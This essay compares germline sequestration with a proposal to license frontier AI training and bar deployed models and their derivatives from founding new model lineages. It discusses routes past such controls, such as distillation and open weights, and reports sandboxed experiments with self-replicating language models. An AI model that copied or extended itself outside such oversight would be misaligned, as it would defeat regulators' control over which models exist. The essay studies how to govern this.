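# Germline sequestration as a model for licensing who may train frontier AI models

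## How animals set aside germ cells, and how AI models descend from one another

In germline sequestration, an animal sets apart the cells whose descendants can become eggs or sperm, often early in its development. These cells make up the germline, and the rest of the body, including skin, liver, muscle and nerve, is the soma. Somatic cells divide, pick up mutations and sometimes crowd out their neighbors, but their lineages end when the body dies because only germline cells give rise to the next generation.

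Germline sequestration suggests a way to regulate AI. A government could allow only license holders to train the most capable models, and could require that the models they deploy, and any modified versions, never be used to produce later generations of models. No single publication appears to set out the whole proposal. Its parts are found in evolutionary biology, a 2026 debate about AI systems that might evolve by natural selection, proposals for licensing AI developers, and technical research on how one model descends from another.

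### Two mutations, one of which can reach a child

Suppose ultraviolet light changes one letter of the DNA in a man's skin cell. As the cell divides, the change spreads to a small patch of skin. If the change speeds up cell division, the patch may grow into a tumor. His children can't inherit the mutation, because skin cells don't become sperm, so the mutation disappears when he dies.

If the same mutation occurs in a cell of his testis that gives rise to sperm, about half of the sperm descended from that cell carry it, because the cell has two copies of most chromosomes and each sperm gets one. Most of those sperm never fertilize an egg. If one does, the child has the mutation in practically every cell, including the germline, and can pass it on.

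*Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?* (Vadlamudi and Aanen, 2025) adopts biologist David Haig's distinction between two stages in the path of cells from parent to offspring. Haig's "germ stem" consists of cells that still have both somatic and reproductive descendants, as in a very young embryo. His "germline", a narrower term than usual, consists of cells that can only become eggs or sperm. A mutation in a germ-stem cell can end up in both a man's skin and his sperm, so the timing of the split between somatic and reproductive cells determines which mutations offspring can inherit.

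Richard Dawkins generalized the contrast between the skin cell and the sperm precursor. He called anything that gets copied a replicator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) gives his definition of a germ-line replicator, "the potential ancestor of an indefinitely long line of descendant replicators", with the DNA in a chicken's egg as the example. The DNA in the chicken's wing is a dead-end replicator, because although it is copied many times as the wing grows, the copying has to stop. Similarly, an AI model may start a long line of successors even if it exists only as one file on a laptop, while a chatbot that runs on ten thousand servers may have none.

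Setting a lineage apart also differs from specializing it. Lanfear (2018), in *Do plants have a segregated germline?*, uses "segregation" for the physical isolation of the germ lineage and "differentiation" for the change in gene activity that turns a stem cell into a recognizable germ cell. A lineage can be segregated long before its cells look different. The timing of segregation varies along a continuum, from as early as the two-cell stage to late in development. The distinction is useful to a regulator because two identical model files can be in different places, one inside a licensed developer's training program and the other on a customer's machine.

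### Weismann's theory, and the barrier later biologists made of it

For most of the nineteenth century, naturalists widely believed that parents could pass on traits they acquired during life. Charles Darwin proposed a mechanism, pangenesis, in which every cell of the body sheds tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs and transmit information about the body's condition to the offspring.

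August Weismann, a zoologist at Freiburg, argued the reverse in an 1885 essay, published in English in 1889 in *Essays Upon Heredity and Kindred Biological Problems*. He proposed that heredity depends on a special substance, the germ-plasm. In his account, the egg uses part of its germ-plasm to build the new body and keeps another part unchanged for the next generation's germ cells. The body is thus an offshoot of the hereditary line and contributes nothing to it. His example was the *Exercierknochen*, a bony growth that soldiers developed from the pressure of the rifle during drill. A son might inherit bone that reacted readily to pressure if his father had been born with it, but he could not inherit the growth, or any extra readiness to form it, as a result of his father's drilling.

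Weismann qualified this more carefully than many who later invoked his name. He thought that an unbroken line of germ *cells* was very rare, and that the hereditary substance persisted instead, often as minute particles inside cells that had yet to become germ cells. He also conceded that the body's nutrition must slightly influence its germ cells. But he denied that this influence could match the acquired character, so that a drilled bone in the father would produce an altered bone in the son.

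Weismann set out the full theory in *Das Keimplasma*, which was published in German in 1892 and in English a year later, according to Zou's *The Germ-Plasm*. *What Is Lost in the Weismann Barrier?* (Bline, Le Goff and Allard, 2020) explains that Weismann supposed cells divide in two ways. In ordinary divisions, both daughter cells receive the complete germ-plasm, which maintains the reserve. In "embryogenic" divisions, the daughter cells receive unequal shares, until a muscle cell holds only the instructions for muscle. In his theory, a somatic cell could not produce a new animal because it no longer had the complete instructions.

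That part was wrong, because, as Bline and colleagues point out, germ cells and somatic cells have the same chromosome contents but regulate and express them differently. Later biologists dropped the proposed mechanism but kept the conclusion. Edmund Beecher Wilson's 1896 textbook had a diagram in which a line of germ cells runs from generation to generation while each body branches off to the side, and others recast the idea in terms of genes. The result is the Weismann barrier, which Solana (2013), in *Closing the circle of germline and stem cells*, defines as the rule that hereditary information can pass from germline to soma but not back.

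The claim is narrower than the word "barrier" suggests. Germ cells can still mutate, as the sperm precursor did, and they still depend on somatic cells, which feed them, signal to them and control their maturation. Bline and colleagues would discard the concept entirely. Their best evidence comes from mice. Sperm take up small RNA molecules (short chemical relatives of DNA that can affect which genes are active) from the tissue of the duct where they mature, and a father's diet or stress changes the RNA they carry. When experimenters injected RNA fragments from the sperm of males on a high-fat diet into fertilized eggs, the offspring developed metabolic problems. Information does therefore pass from the body to the germline, which undermines any claim of complete isolation. But the finding does not show that a mutation in a somatic cell's DNA gets into the sperm, so the skin-cell example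 still holds.

### Selection among the parts of a body

Weismann's question was about heredity. The reason to think of sequestration as a form of control comes from a later question, about why the cells of a body cooperate at all. Each cell descends from ancestors that lived and reproduced alone. Mutation makes the cells of a body differ, and a cell that divides faster leaves more descendants in that body, even if this harms the animal. Selection among the parts of a larger unit is called lower-level selection, and cancer is its familiar outcome. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) observe in *Multicellularity in animals* that cancer cells usually leave no descendants outside the body they arise in, so whatever they evolve is lost when that body dies.

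The biologist Leo Buss based a history of development on such conflicts in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987). Seger (1988), reviewing the book, notes that animals seldom reproduce by splitting or budding, often die of cancer and almost always sequester a germline, whereas plants often reproduce without sex, seldom die of cancer and almost never sequester one. Buss explained this pattern by arguing that the individual organism itself had to evolve, in stages, as some cell lines forced others into specialized roles in which they could no longer reproduce. Howe and colleagues describe how early sequestration could have evolved. In an early animal where any cell might still contribute to the next generation, a mutation could make the cell carrying it commit to the germline sooner. That cell would enter the germline before competing cells, and its offspring would consist of cells that also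 commit early. Early sequestration would then spread unless it did too much harm in other ways.

This may not have happened. The scheme needs a good deal of genetic variation to arise within one developing body, and Seger doubted that plausible mutation rates would supply it. He wanted mathematical models, which the book lacked. He also thought Buss's evidence from slime molds was misleading, because their bodies form when separate amoebae crawl together, so a cheating strain can exploit unrelated ones, while an embryo grows from a single cell. Howe and colleagues offer a milder version in which germline and soma probably divided because specialization was advantageous, and the reduction of conflict may only afterwards have favored an earlier division during development. The pattern is also not universal. Buss (1983), in *Evolution, development, and the units of selection*, had himself written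 that Weismann's doctrine does not apply to protists, fungi or plants and is an unsupported assumption for 19 phyla (major groups) of animals.

The analogy depends only on the logic of selection. If thousands of modified versions of a model circulate and people copy the ones they like, those versions will spread, and they may include one with its safety training removed. The licensing proposal aims to keep a version's success at being copied from shaping the next generation of frontier models.

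### How a model is made, and the ways one comes from another

A frontier AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the output for each input.

Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the model some text, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next word, and computes an error, *L* = −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near one and grows as *p* falls. The program then uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight *w* slightly to reduce the error, and replaces *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. It repeats this over trillions of words. Further training on example conversations, and with rewards for good answers, turns the text predictor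 into an assistant.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Standard designs take roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of training text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Frontier training is training that produces a model at or near the highest capability of its time.

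The finished weights are a file, so the simplest descendant is an exact copy, which requires only storage and bandwidth. Fine-tuning runs the same weight-adjusting procedure but starts from an existing model instead of random numbers, usually with far less computation and data (a few thousand medical dialogues, for example). The resulting model keeps most of the original's abilities.

An adapter adds a small set of new weights to a parent model without changing the existing ones. For example, a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A common type of adapter adds to *W* the product of two smaller tables, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. The user then runs the model with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. People can distribute the adapter as a small file that does nothing without its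 parent. Because that file is not a complete model, a statute that covers only "models" might not apply to it.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single model. The simplest method averages each weight with the corresponding weights in the other models. Merging works best when the parents are fine-tuned versions of a common ancestor, and it needs hardly any computation. Because a merged model has more than one parent, the family tree of models is a network.

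In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers, without transferring any weights. The student may differ from the teacher in size and design, and may start from random weights or from a third model. The nearest biological parallel is the RNA in mouse sperm, because information reaches the germline although no somatic cell does. Distillation is a bigger problem than this parallel suggests, because a student can pick up a large share of its teacher's skill.

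The routes open to an outsider depend on how the developer deploys the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the user sends inputs and receives outputs. The user cannot copy or merge the model, and can fine-tune it only if the provider sells that as a service, but can still distill it by training another model on its outputs. Open weights are weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and change, which makes every route available. The developer may attach release terms, which are private legal conditions on use, but cannot recall copies.

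A skin cell carries a full genome but does not start a lasting lineage, because of its position in the body, the body's regulation of it, and the body's eventual death. The analogy's first serious problem is that a downloaded model is also complete but has no body to regulate it and no natural lifespan. Law or engineering would have to supply both constraints.

### The proposed rule

In two sentences, the rule would read: *Only license holders may carry out frontier training. The models they deploy, and the derivatives of those models, may not found new lines.*

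A training license is permission from a public authority to carry out frontier training. A derivative is a model made by changing or combining the weights of existing models. In the analogy, the licensed developers' own succession of models corresponds to the germline, and deployed models and their derivatives correspond to the soma. Deployed models and derivatives may multiply and specialize as long as nothing in them enters the succession. A distilled student takes no weights from its teacher, so it is not a derivative under this definition, and the restriction does not clearly cover it.

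Anyone drafting the rule has to begin with what sequestration protects animals from and what gets through anyway. They then have to define "found new lines" by deciding which of copying, fine-tuning, merging and distilling count as reproduction, and which count as growth within one generation. They also have to decide when modification that anyone may do becomes training that needs a license, and who should be able to hold one. Other open questions are how much fine-tuning can change in a model that is already in use, whether hosted or downloaded, and whether any measure can keep open weights from founding new lines once strangers have them. The outputs of deployed models end up in the data for new ones whether or not anybody intends distillation, so the drafter has to decide what should happen to those outputs too. Finally, a regulator needs some way to check that the barrier is holding,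 and it has to be settled which lineage records (records of the models, data and changes from which a model descends), tests or inspections would show this.

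## What sequestration does for an animal, and what it leaves undone

Setting germ cells aside limits how long cells can compete with one another before the winners can no longer become eggs or sperm. The body's other cells still mutate and compete after that. The benefit depends on how fast a mutant lineage can spread.

### How long a faster-dividing cell needs to take over

Suppose that each time the normal cells of a tissue divide, a mutant lineage outgrows them by a factor of *e*^*s*. Growth that both kinds of cell share cancels out, so after *t* divisions

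odds(*t*) = odds(0) × *e*^(*st*)

where the odds are the number of mutant cells divided by the number of normal ones. The mutant's share of the tissue is odds / (1 + odds). The table starts from one mutant per million normal cells and sets *s* at 0.1, which means about 10.5 percent extra growth per division. These are illustrative values, not measurements.

| Divisions | Odds multiplied by | Mutant share of the tissue |
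|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 in a million |
| 30 | 20 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 2% |
| 140 | 1.2 million | 55% |
| 200 | 485 million | 99.8% |

When *s* is 0.1, the mutant is barely noticeable for the first hundred divisions but makes up nearly the whole tissue after two hundred. It reaches half the tissue after ln(1,000,000)/*s* divisions, which is 138 in this case and 69 when *s* is 0.2. An early cutoff therefore gives selection little chance to spread the mutant, while a late one may come after the mutant has already taken over.

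Many animals separate their germline very early. Howe and colleagues report that the two founding germ cells of the nematode worm *C. elegans* are distinct after four divisions, and in sea urchins the germline separates between the third and fourth. Mice take about six and a half days from fertilization and humans take several weeks, which is still long before either can reproduce. At the sixteen-cell stage, a single mutant cell is a sixteenth of the embryo, so the one-in-a-million starting point does not apply. Separation at that stage helps mainly because there have been so few divisions in which a mutation could arise.

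Sequestration protects the germline from competitors in the rest of the body, but germ cells still compete with each other. They keep dividing after the separation, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Human sperm precursors have gone through about 30 divisions by puberty and 400 by the age of 30, according to *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* (Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues, 2016).

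### Why early sequestration may have evolved

The calculation describes an effect of early separation, but that effect may not be why early separation evolved. Buss attributed it to conflict among cells. Radzvilavicius and colleagues object that most animals grow from a single cell, so a selfish mutation has to arise and spread within one body. If an offspring inherits the mutation, all of its cells carry it, so they have no cooperative cells to exploit, and the offspring has to compete as a whole with healthier animals. Howe and colleagues add that the earliest animals probably had few cells, which gave mutants little chance to appear before reproduction.

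Direct evidence of cheating is also limited. Apart from cancer, Howe and colleagues find few examples in complex organisms, and most involve separate individuals that fuse. After two colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* fuse, some strains stop helping to build the body. They persist only in the blood-borne stem cells and the reproductive organs, and live off the body that the other strain maintains. The two strains come from different parents, so the example provides little evidence about the cells of an ordinary embryo.

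A second explanation is that sequestration reduces the number of mutations that offspring inherit. Lanfear gives three ways it could do so. It shuts out mutations from highly active somatic cells, it allows germ cells to divide more slowly, and it allows selection to favor keeping them away from heat and ultraviolet light. Radzvilavicius and colleagues doubt that this explanation fits males, because the testis has a high metabolic rate and its cells divide throughout life. But the male germline is unusually well protected. Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, found that mutations build up about eight times more slowly in sperm than in blood from the same men. The number of cell divisions evidently does not determine the number of mutations. Leroy (2023), in *Re-evaluating the driving force behind mutations*,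 likewise reports that new mutations in tropical trees increase with the tree's age, not with how often its cells have divided.

Weismann stressed specialization. A cell that never has to found a new animal can become a neuron or a muscle fiber. The green alga *Volvox* shows the benefit. Howe and colleagues explain that in this group of algae a cell cannot reproduce and keep swimming for long at the same time. In *Gonium*, a relative of *Volvox*, every cell has to switch between the two jobs, whereas *Volvox* has separate cells for each and grows larger. Specialization explains why there is a germline and a soma better than it explains why they separate early. Radzvilavicius and colleagues point out that plants, flatworms and jellyfish relatives all have specialized tissues, yet make eggs and sperm from stem cells that also build the body.

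Their own explanation starts with mitochondria, the structures in a cell that release energy from food. A cell contains many mitochondria, which have their own small genome. When the cell divides, its mitochondria double in number and go at random to the two daughter cells, so one may get more faulty mitochondria than the other.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues modeled an organism that makes its sex cells from adult stem cells after ten rounds of division. They asked when a gene that sets those cells aside after three rounds would spread. Mitochondria in the model come from only one parent. They mutate through copying errors at each division and through background damage that builds up over time whether or not the cell divides. If *m* of a cell's *M* mitochondria are mutant, the cell's fitness is 1 − (*m*/*M*)². A cell has 75 percent of full fitness when half its mitochondria are mutant and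 36 percent when 80 percent are. The adult's fitness equals that of its least fit tissue.

Early sequestration in this model avoids seven rounds of copying errors, but it also gives up seven rounds of random sorting. That sorting would have produced some eggs with hardly any faulty mitochondria, which selection could have favored in the next generation. Early sequestration is an advantage when copying errors are frequent compared with background damage, and a disadvantage otherwise. An early germline was harder to evolve in a more complex animal with eight tissues than in an animal with one.

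The model therefore predicts that animals set aside their germline early if their mitochondria mutate quickly and late if their mitochondria mutate slowly. It also offers a reason why animals make far more egg precursors than they need and then lose most of them. The extra cell divisions restore variation among the eggs. Radzvilavicius and colleagues suggest that early sequestration spread when animals began to hunt during the Cambrian period, because active bodies replace their tissues faster and so make more copying errors.

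Plants, sponges and corals all separate their germlines late and all have slowly changing mitochondrial DNA, as Galtier (2011) had already noted in *The intriguing evolutionary dynamics of plant mitochondrial DNA*. This broad pattern fits the model, but Galtier suggested that cause and effect might run the other way. In mammals, the number of mitochondria per cell drops to about ten on the way to the germline, which quickly sorts the variants. Organisms without such a step may have needed better DNA repair, which would slow mutation. Lanfear also objects that the model left out two features of plants. Their mitochondrial genomes change little letter by letter but vary enormously in size and structure, and they also have chloroplasts, whose DNA mutates faster.

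Biologists have not settled on any of these explanations. Someone drafting licensing rules can still borrow sequestration's effect on selection, which holds however sequestration evolved. But the large number of animals that sequester a germline is not good evidence that sequestration evolved because of conflict among cells.

### Animals that separate the germline late or never

Many animals live without early germline sequestration. Howe and colleagues list only a handful of major groups with strict, early separation, including vertebrates, mollusks, and the group that contains insects and nematodes. Sponges, *Hydra* and planarian flatworms keep stem cells throughout life that can supply both the body and the germline. Laboratories have maintained asexual strains of one flatworm for decades. These worms reproduce only by splitting, apparently never pass through a single-cell stage, and seem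 to function as well as their sexual relatives. They carry more mitochondrial diversity than the sexual strains, so selection within the body has variation to act on, but nobody has tracked that variation closely enough to say what effect selection has.

Two other controls may explain how such animals cope. First, most of them start again from a single cell at least occasionally. This sorts mutant and normal cells into different offspring, so normal cells no longer mask the effects of a harmful mutation. Second, bodies police their cells. Tissues confine stem cells to fixed sites and the immune system attacks tumors, which Howe and colleagues compare to honeybee workers removing eggs laid by other workers. They doubt that policing could suppress conflict completely.

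Corals allow a more direct test of the Weismann barrier, because a colony can live for centuries and accumulate mutations as it grows. In *Inheritance of somatic mutations by animal offspring*, Vasquez Kuntz, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) studied eggs from an elkhorn coral in Curaçao that happened to develop without sperm from another individual, so the researchers could trace every inherited mutation to a single parent. They compared tissue from the parent colony and five neighboring colonies, which all turned out to be the same genetic individual, and identified 268 somatic mutations. Of these, 134 appeared in at least one of 30 single-parent offspring, which is the "50%" in their summary. Each offspring carried only 11 to 50 of the mutations.

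The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The team checked ten of the mutations by another method and could confirm only two. They had not chosen the ten at random, so the failure rate may not apply to the rest. But their genotyping chip has a known error rate of up to 0.5 percent, and those errors could account for nearly a hundred of the 268 mutations.

López-Nandam, Albright and colleagues (2023), in *Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal*, used stricter controls on a related species. They broke branches off three colonies just before spawning, let each branch release its eggs and sperm into its own container, and sequenced every sample twice. The repeat sequencing removed more than 90 percent of the apparent mutations. On average, 26 percent of the mutations that remained in a branch also appeared in its sperm. A mutation's frequency in the branch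 was almost useless for predicting its frequency in the sperm, which is hard to explain if ordinary body cells turn into sperm. López-Nandam and colleagues conclude that long-lived stem cells produce both tissues, and that the shared mutations arose in those stem cells. They estimate that this gives the sperm 66 percent more variants than an embryonic germline would.

Whether corals "pass on somatic mutations" depends partly on how one classifies their stem cells. In Haig's terms they are germ stem cells, because their descendants include both germ cells and body cells. If a colony keeps using one stock of cells for both purposes, a mutation can be inherited without a mature skin cell returning to the germline. The single-cell stage can even make such a mutation more common. *Mosaic Accumulation of Somatic Genetic Variation and Estimates of Age* reports that mutations in elkhorn coral often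 stay at low frequency within a colony, but one that gets into an egg or sperm can become fixed in a new individual.

### Plants, where position does much of the work

Textbooks usually say that plants set aside their germlines just before flowering or not at all. Lanfear argues that biologists have mostly inferred this from the late appearance of recognizable germ cells, which shows only that the germline has separated by then. He thinks many plants have at least a "functional germline", a group of slowly dividing cells at the growing tip that produces both flowers and other tissue. In one experiment on the weed *Arabidopsis*, researchers applied a dye that becomes visible only once a cell divides. The dye soon became visible in most cells at the tip, but in a few it did not appear until around the time of flowering.

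Even a long-lived tree might need only about 100 cell divisions per generation in this lineage, and Lanfear suggests that the timing of the split may then hardly matter. The table supports him when the mutant's advantage is mild, since the mutant makes up only 2 percent of the tissue after 100 divisions. If mutations accumulate with age, as Leroy reports, a slow-dividing lineage in an old tree would still collect them, but a mutant that spreads by dividing faster would have few chances to spread.

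Some trees seem to pass on many of the somatic mutations they accumulate. Hanlon, Otto and Aitken (2019), in *Somatic mutations substantially increase the per‐generation mutation rate*, compared DNA from the tops and bottoms of 20 old Sitka spruces averaging 76 meters tall. They estimated 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ somatic mutations per DNA letter per generation, one of the highest rates known in any organism with complex cells.

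Potatoes have a partial barrier. The growing tip has three layers of stem cells. The outer layer makes the plant's skin, and the second gives rise to eggs and pollen. Amundson, Marimuthu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial variation in the mutation rate within the plant shoot apical meristem*, counted 1,777 mutations in the outer layer of the variety Desiree and 383 in the inner layers. In another variety, Red Polenta, the counts were 1,195 and 750. In Red Polenta's seed-grown offspring, they found the inner-layer mutations but not the outer-layer ones. *The vast majority of somatic mutations in plants are layer-specific* reports a similar division in an apricot tree, with more than 90 percent of the somatic mutations it describes confined to a single layer.

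The separation depends on where cells are, and it can fail. A cell that divides in an unusual direction, sometimes after an injury, can push its descendants into the next layer. Amundson and colleagues also grew whole Red Polenta plants from single leaf cells after dissolving the cell walls. Six of these plants came from the outer layer, whose mutations had not reached the seed-grown offspring. Those outer-layer cells could still found a new plant, but their position had kept them from doing so. In Desiree, by contrast, all 34 plants regrown from pieces of stem came from the inner layers, and the researchers concluded that its outer layer had effectively lost this ability.

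Cell walls give plants another kind of protection. They keep cells from migrating, so, as Lanfear notes, plants do not get cancers that spread through the body. In Buss's view, this is why plants could do without a sequestered germline. A model file has no comparable barrier, so anyone who holds it can send it anywhere.

### Cancer, and cancers that outlive their host

In animals, sequestration keeps a tumor's mutations out of the next generation but does nothing for the animal that has the tumor. Selection among body cells can spread mutations through much of a tissue within one lifetime. Neville and colleagues cite work showing that 30 to 50 percent of cells in the skin, esophagus and lining of the womb often carry a driver mutation, meaning one that helps its cell lineage expand. Most of that tissue is healthy. Where it isn't, the animal must rely on other defenses, such as tumor-suppressor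 genes and the immune system.

Howe and colleagues explain why those defenses have a large advantage. Genes that suppress tumors have been selected over many generations of animals, while each tumor starts afresh. A tumor also faces conditions that change from month to month and vary across the body, and a successful mutant usually can't spread beyond its host. Cancers can adapt in simple ways, such as spreading to new organs, but they run out of time to develop anything elaborate.

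Transmissible cancers are the exception because their cells pass from one animal to another, as happens in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, and the line continues after its first host dies. Howe and colleagues note that these cancers show adaptations for evading their hosts' defenses, as expected when selection can act over more than one host's lifetime. A sequestered germline doesn't stop them because they spread without entering it. Published model weights can be compared to these cancers because they, too, can outlast the service they came from.

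The rest of the body can also influence the germline without any cell crossing into it, as in the mouse experiments with sperm RNA. A search for inherited DNA mutations would have missed this influence. Because the researchers injected the RNA themselves, the experiments show that RNA can carry such an effect, but not how much of it is passed on in ordinary reproduction.

### Selection among the cells that make sperm

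Sequestration also does not stop germ cells from competing with one another. Biologists had known for some time that certain mutations help sperm precursors multiply and also cause severe disorders in children, which is why those disorders become more common as fathers get older. They had identified 13 genes in which such mutations occur. Most mutations in sperm are so rare that ordinary sequencing cannot distinguish them from sequencing errors.

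Neville and colleagues sequenced 81 semen samples from men aged 24 to 75, using a method that reads both strands of each DNA molecule and makes fewer than five errors per billion letters. They deeply sequenced the protein-coding part of the genome in 38 samples and 263 genes already linked to cancer in all 81, and found more than 35,000 coding mutations.

To detect selection, they compared mutations that alter a protein with mutations that leave it unchanged. Protein-altering mutations were 7 percent more common (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 10 percent) than the mutation process alone would predict, which implies that about one in fifteen had helped its lineage expand. The team found 40 genes under such selection, 31 of them newly identified. The excess of protein-altering mutations appeared to grow with the men's age, but that trend was not statistically significant.

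Mutations likely to cause disease showed a clearer relation to age. From mutation alone, the researchers expected to find them in 0.73 percent of sperm at age 30 and 1.6 percent at 70, but the fitted values were 2 percent and 4.5 percent. Many of these mutations may prevent fertilization or end the pregnancy, so not every sperm carrying one would lead to an affected child.

The simple formula also greatly overestimates how far mutants spread in the testis. With *s* at 0.1, the 400 divisions behind a 30-year-old's sperm would multiply a mutant's odds by more than 10¹⁷, and practically all his sperm would be mutant. But only 1 to 3 percent of sperm from middle-aged and older men carry a known driver mutation. The formula assumes that every cell competes with every other, but the structure of the testis can limit this competition because its stem cells sit along narrow tubes. Neville and colleagues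 think this layout, together with the low mutation rate, keeps mutant lineages from spreading far.

The follow-up study *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk* (Neville, Neuser and colleagues, 2026) examined sperm from 127 fathers of children with disorders caused by new mutations. Their sperm looked much like other men's. Known driver mutations under selection accounted for only about 18 percent of its estimated disease burden. Another 74 percent came from other rare mutations that build up with age, and the remaining 8 percent from mutations in the father's own early embryonic life. Those early mutations were rare but mattered a great deal to the families concerned. In one father, 14.8 percent of sperm carried the harmful variant.

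Selection over later generations mostly removes the mutations that competition in the testis favors. Neville and colleagues (2025) took the genes in which sperm had more disabling mutations than expected and checked them against a database of about 126,000 people. In 27 of the 31 genes, the population had fewer such mutations than expected, because people who carry them tend to leave fewer descendants. In the other four it had more, apparently because new mutations were arising faster than selection could remove them.

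### What a barrier needs in order to work

A rule modeled on sequestration would have to supply the conditions that the biology shows to matter.

1. The licensed line has to branch off before deployment. If a developer trains the next model from a copy that users never modified, competition among their versions cannot affect its weights. If it starts from the most popular version in circulation, that competition has already shaped the next generation.

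2. Whatever both lines descend from needs the closest testing. A fault that is present before the split ends up in the deployed models and in their successors alike, just as a mutation in a father's early embryo can reach both his body and his sperm.

3. The rule should state whether deployed models are *unable* to found new lines or only forbidden to. Red Polenta's outer cells stayed out of the next generation until someone moved them. A barrier that depends on position needs someone to guard the position.

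4. It has to cover information as well as weights, and so do the checks on it, or distillation will go unnoticed.

5. Lines outside the license need something to end them or hold them in place, as death does for the cells of an animal's body and walls do for the cells of a plant.

6. Deployed models need safety controls of their own. A model that can never have a successor can still do serious damage while it is in use.

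7. Someone other than the developer has to be able to reject a new model before anything descends from it. License holders will compete with one another, much as sperm precursors do, and what wins that contest may be bad for the next generation. Judging each new model as a whole, at a single point before it has descendants, would do the work that the single-cell stage does in animals.

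## Deciding which AI activities count as founding a new generation

A biologist can tell whether a cell belongs to the germline by tracing its descendants to see if any become eggs or sperm. Someone drafting a licensing rule has no equivalent test for AI, because the weights, the training run, or the developer's data and know-how could each be treated as the germline. That choice determines which people and acts the rule restricts.

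### Three candidates for the germline

The weights seem most like DNA, so a rule based on that comparison would restrict who may hold, change or combine model files. It would cover fine-tuned models, adapters, merges and models that alter themselves. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights got better at unseen problems by editing its own weights, without any training. A rule that mentioned only training would miss such edits.

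A model runs on the same weights that a successor could inherit, so a licensing rule based on changes to existing weights would cover activities it shouldn't. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to summarize patient notes changes the model's weights, but in the analogy this is a tissue specializing, which a sequestration rule has no reason to stop. A rule based on weight changes would also miss a company that trains a frontier model from randomly initialized weights, since that model inherits none.

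The second candidate is the training run, which begins a new model much as a fertilized egg begins a new body. A rule based on training runs would restrict an activity that needs a lot of hardware, and would not affect most people who hold model files. But someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for an afternoon also ends up with a model near the frontier, and the amount of computation used in that fine-tuning reveals almost nothing about what the model inherited.

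When a developer trains a model from scratch, the data, the code and the staff's experience pass from the old model to the new one. This third candidate for the germline comes closest to describing how a leading company's models descend from one another. A rule built on it would have to restrict access to datasets, the publication of methods and perhaps the movement of employees between companies. The germline's boundary would also be hard to define. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the transfer of agency to AI, compares the first stage of training to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, because the words and phrases people use most often become embedded in the model. On that view, the germline includes much of what people have written, which no authority could license.

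The training run is the best place to start, because somebody has to carry it out and an authority can permit or refuse it. The rule can then treat weights and data as inputs and limit which ones a run may use.

### Five ways for one model to descend from another

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) classifies the ways a language model could reproduce by what the offspring inherits, where variation comes from and what a copy costs. The table uses the same headings for the five routes a regulator is most likely to encounter. Its figures for distillation and training from scratch are for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion weights.

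| Route | What the new model inherits | Where differences come from | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | All the weights | Nowhere, because the copy is identical | Storage and bandwidth |
| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, slightly changed, and most of its abilities | The new training data | One training run, usually short |
| Merging | Weights from two or more parents | The choice of parents and the share each contributes | Hardly any computation |
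| Distillation | Part of the teacher's knowledge, but no weights | The teacher's choice of answers, and whatever the student fails to learn | Two or three days on one processor for a weak copy |
| Training from scratch | No weights, only data, code and know-how | Random starting weights, and changes to the data or design | About 10²³ operations |

Exact copying is the easiest activity to classify. Hintze argues that a model that reproduces by copying its own file cannot evolve, because evolution needs differences between parent and offspring. That is true of a single line of identical copies, but if several different models are already in circulation, copying can make one of them more common. The basic model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) has two lineages and no mutation, so selection can change each lineage's share of the population but can't produce a new kind of behavior.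 A rule can therefore leave exact copying out of its definition of founding a generation, though copying may need restrictions for other reasons, such as theft.

Merging models deserves close attention even though it takes little compute. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares it to genetic recombination, in which offspring receive a mixture of genes from two parents. A rare capability can disappear when each model learns from a single parent, but merging parents with complementary strengths can reassemble it. A regulator who tests derivatives one at a time could therefore pass two models that are harmless separately but harmful when merged.

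### Hintze's experiments on models that reproduce

Hintze, who works on artificial evolution at Dalarna University in Sweden, wanted to know whether a language model can meet the Darwinian definition of life, which requires reproduction, inherited variation and differences in reproductive success. Most of his experiments used models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, small enough that he could train a new one for every offspring. The experiments ran in a sealed environment with no network access.

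In the first group of experiments, each model produced a text that served as its genome. The environment used this text to build and train a child from scratch, and the child learned to produce the text itself. Errors in the text served as mutations. Hintze deliberately started with a poor copier, which reproduced its genome exactly in only 5.5 percent of its offspring. A population of 100 then competed for a fixed amount of computation. After 16 generations, 92 percent of offspring had exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and every surviving model carried both.

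In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate, without checking that their offspring could reproduce. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring were sterile, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also followed single lineages for longer. One carried instructions for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. He selected for success at the game, and the lineage played perfectly after 107 steps. Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on which offspring survived. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had errors, and the model answered 84 of 100 questions about them correctly. No frontier developer makes models by having them recite their own source code, so the rate of decay is weak evidence about commercial AI.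 Still, a license holder that selects each generation for benchmark scores should not expect untested safety properties to stay intact.

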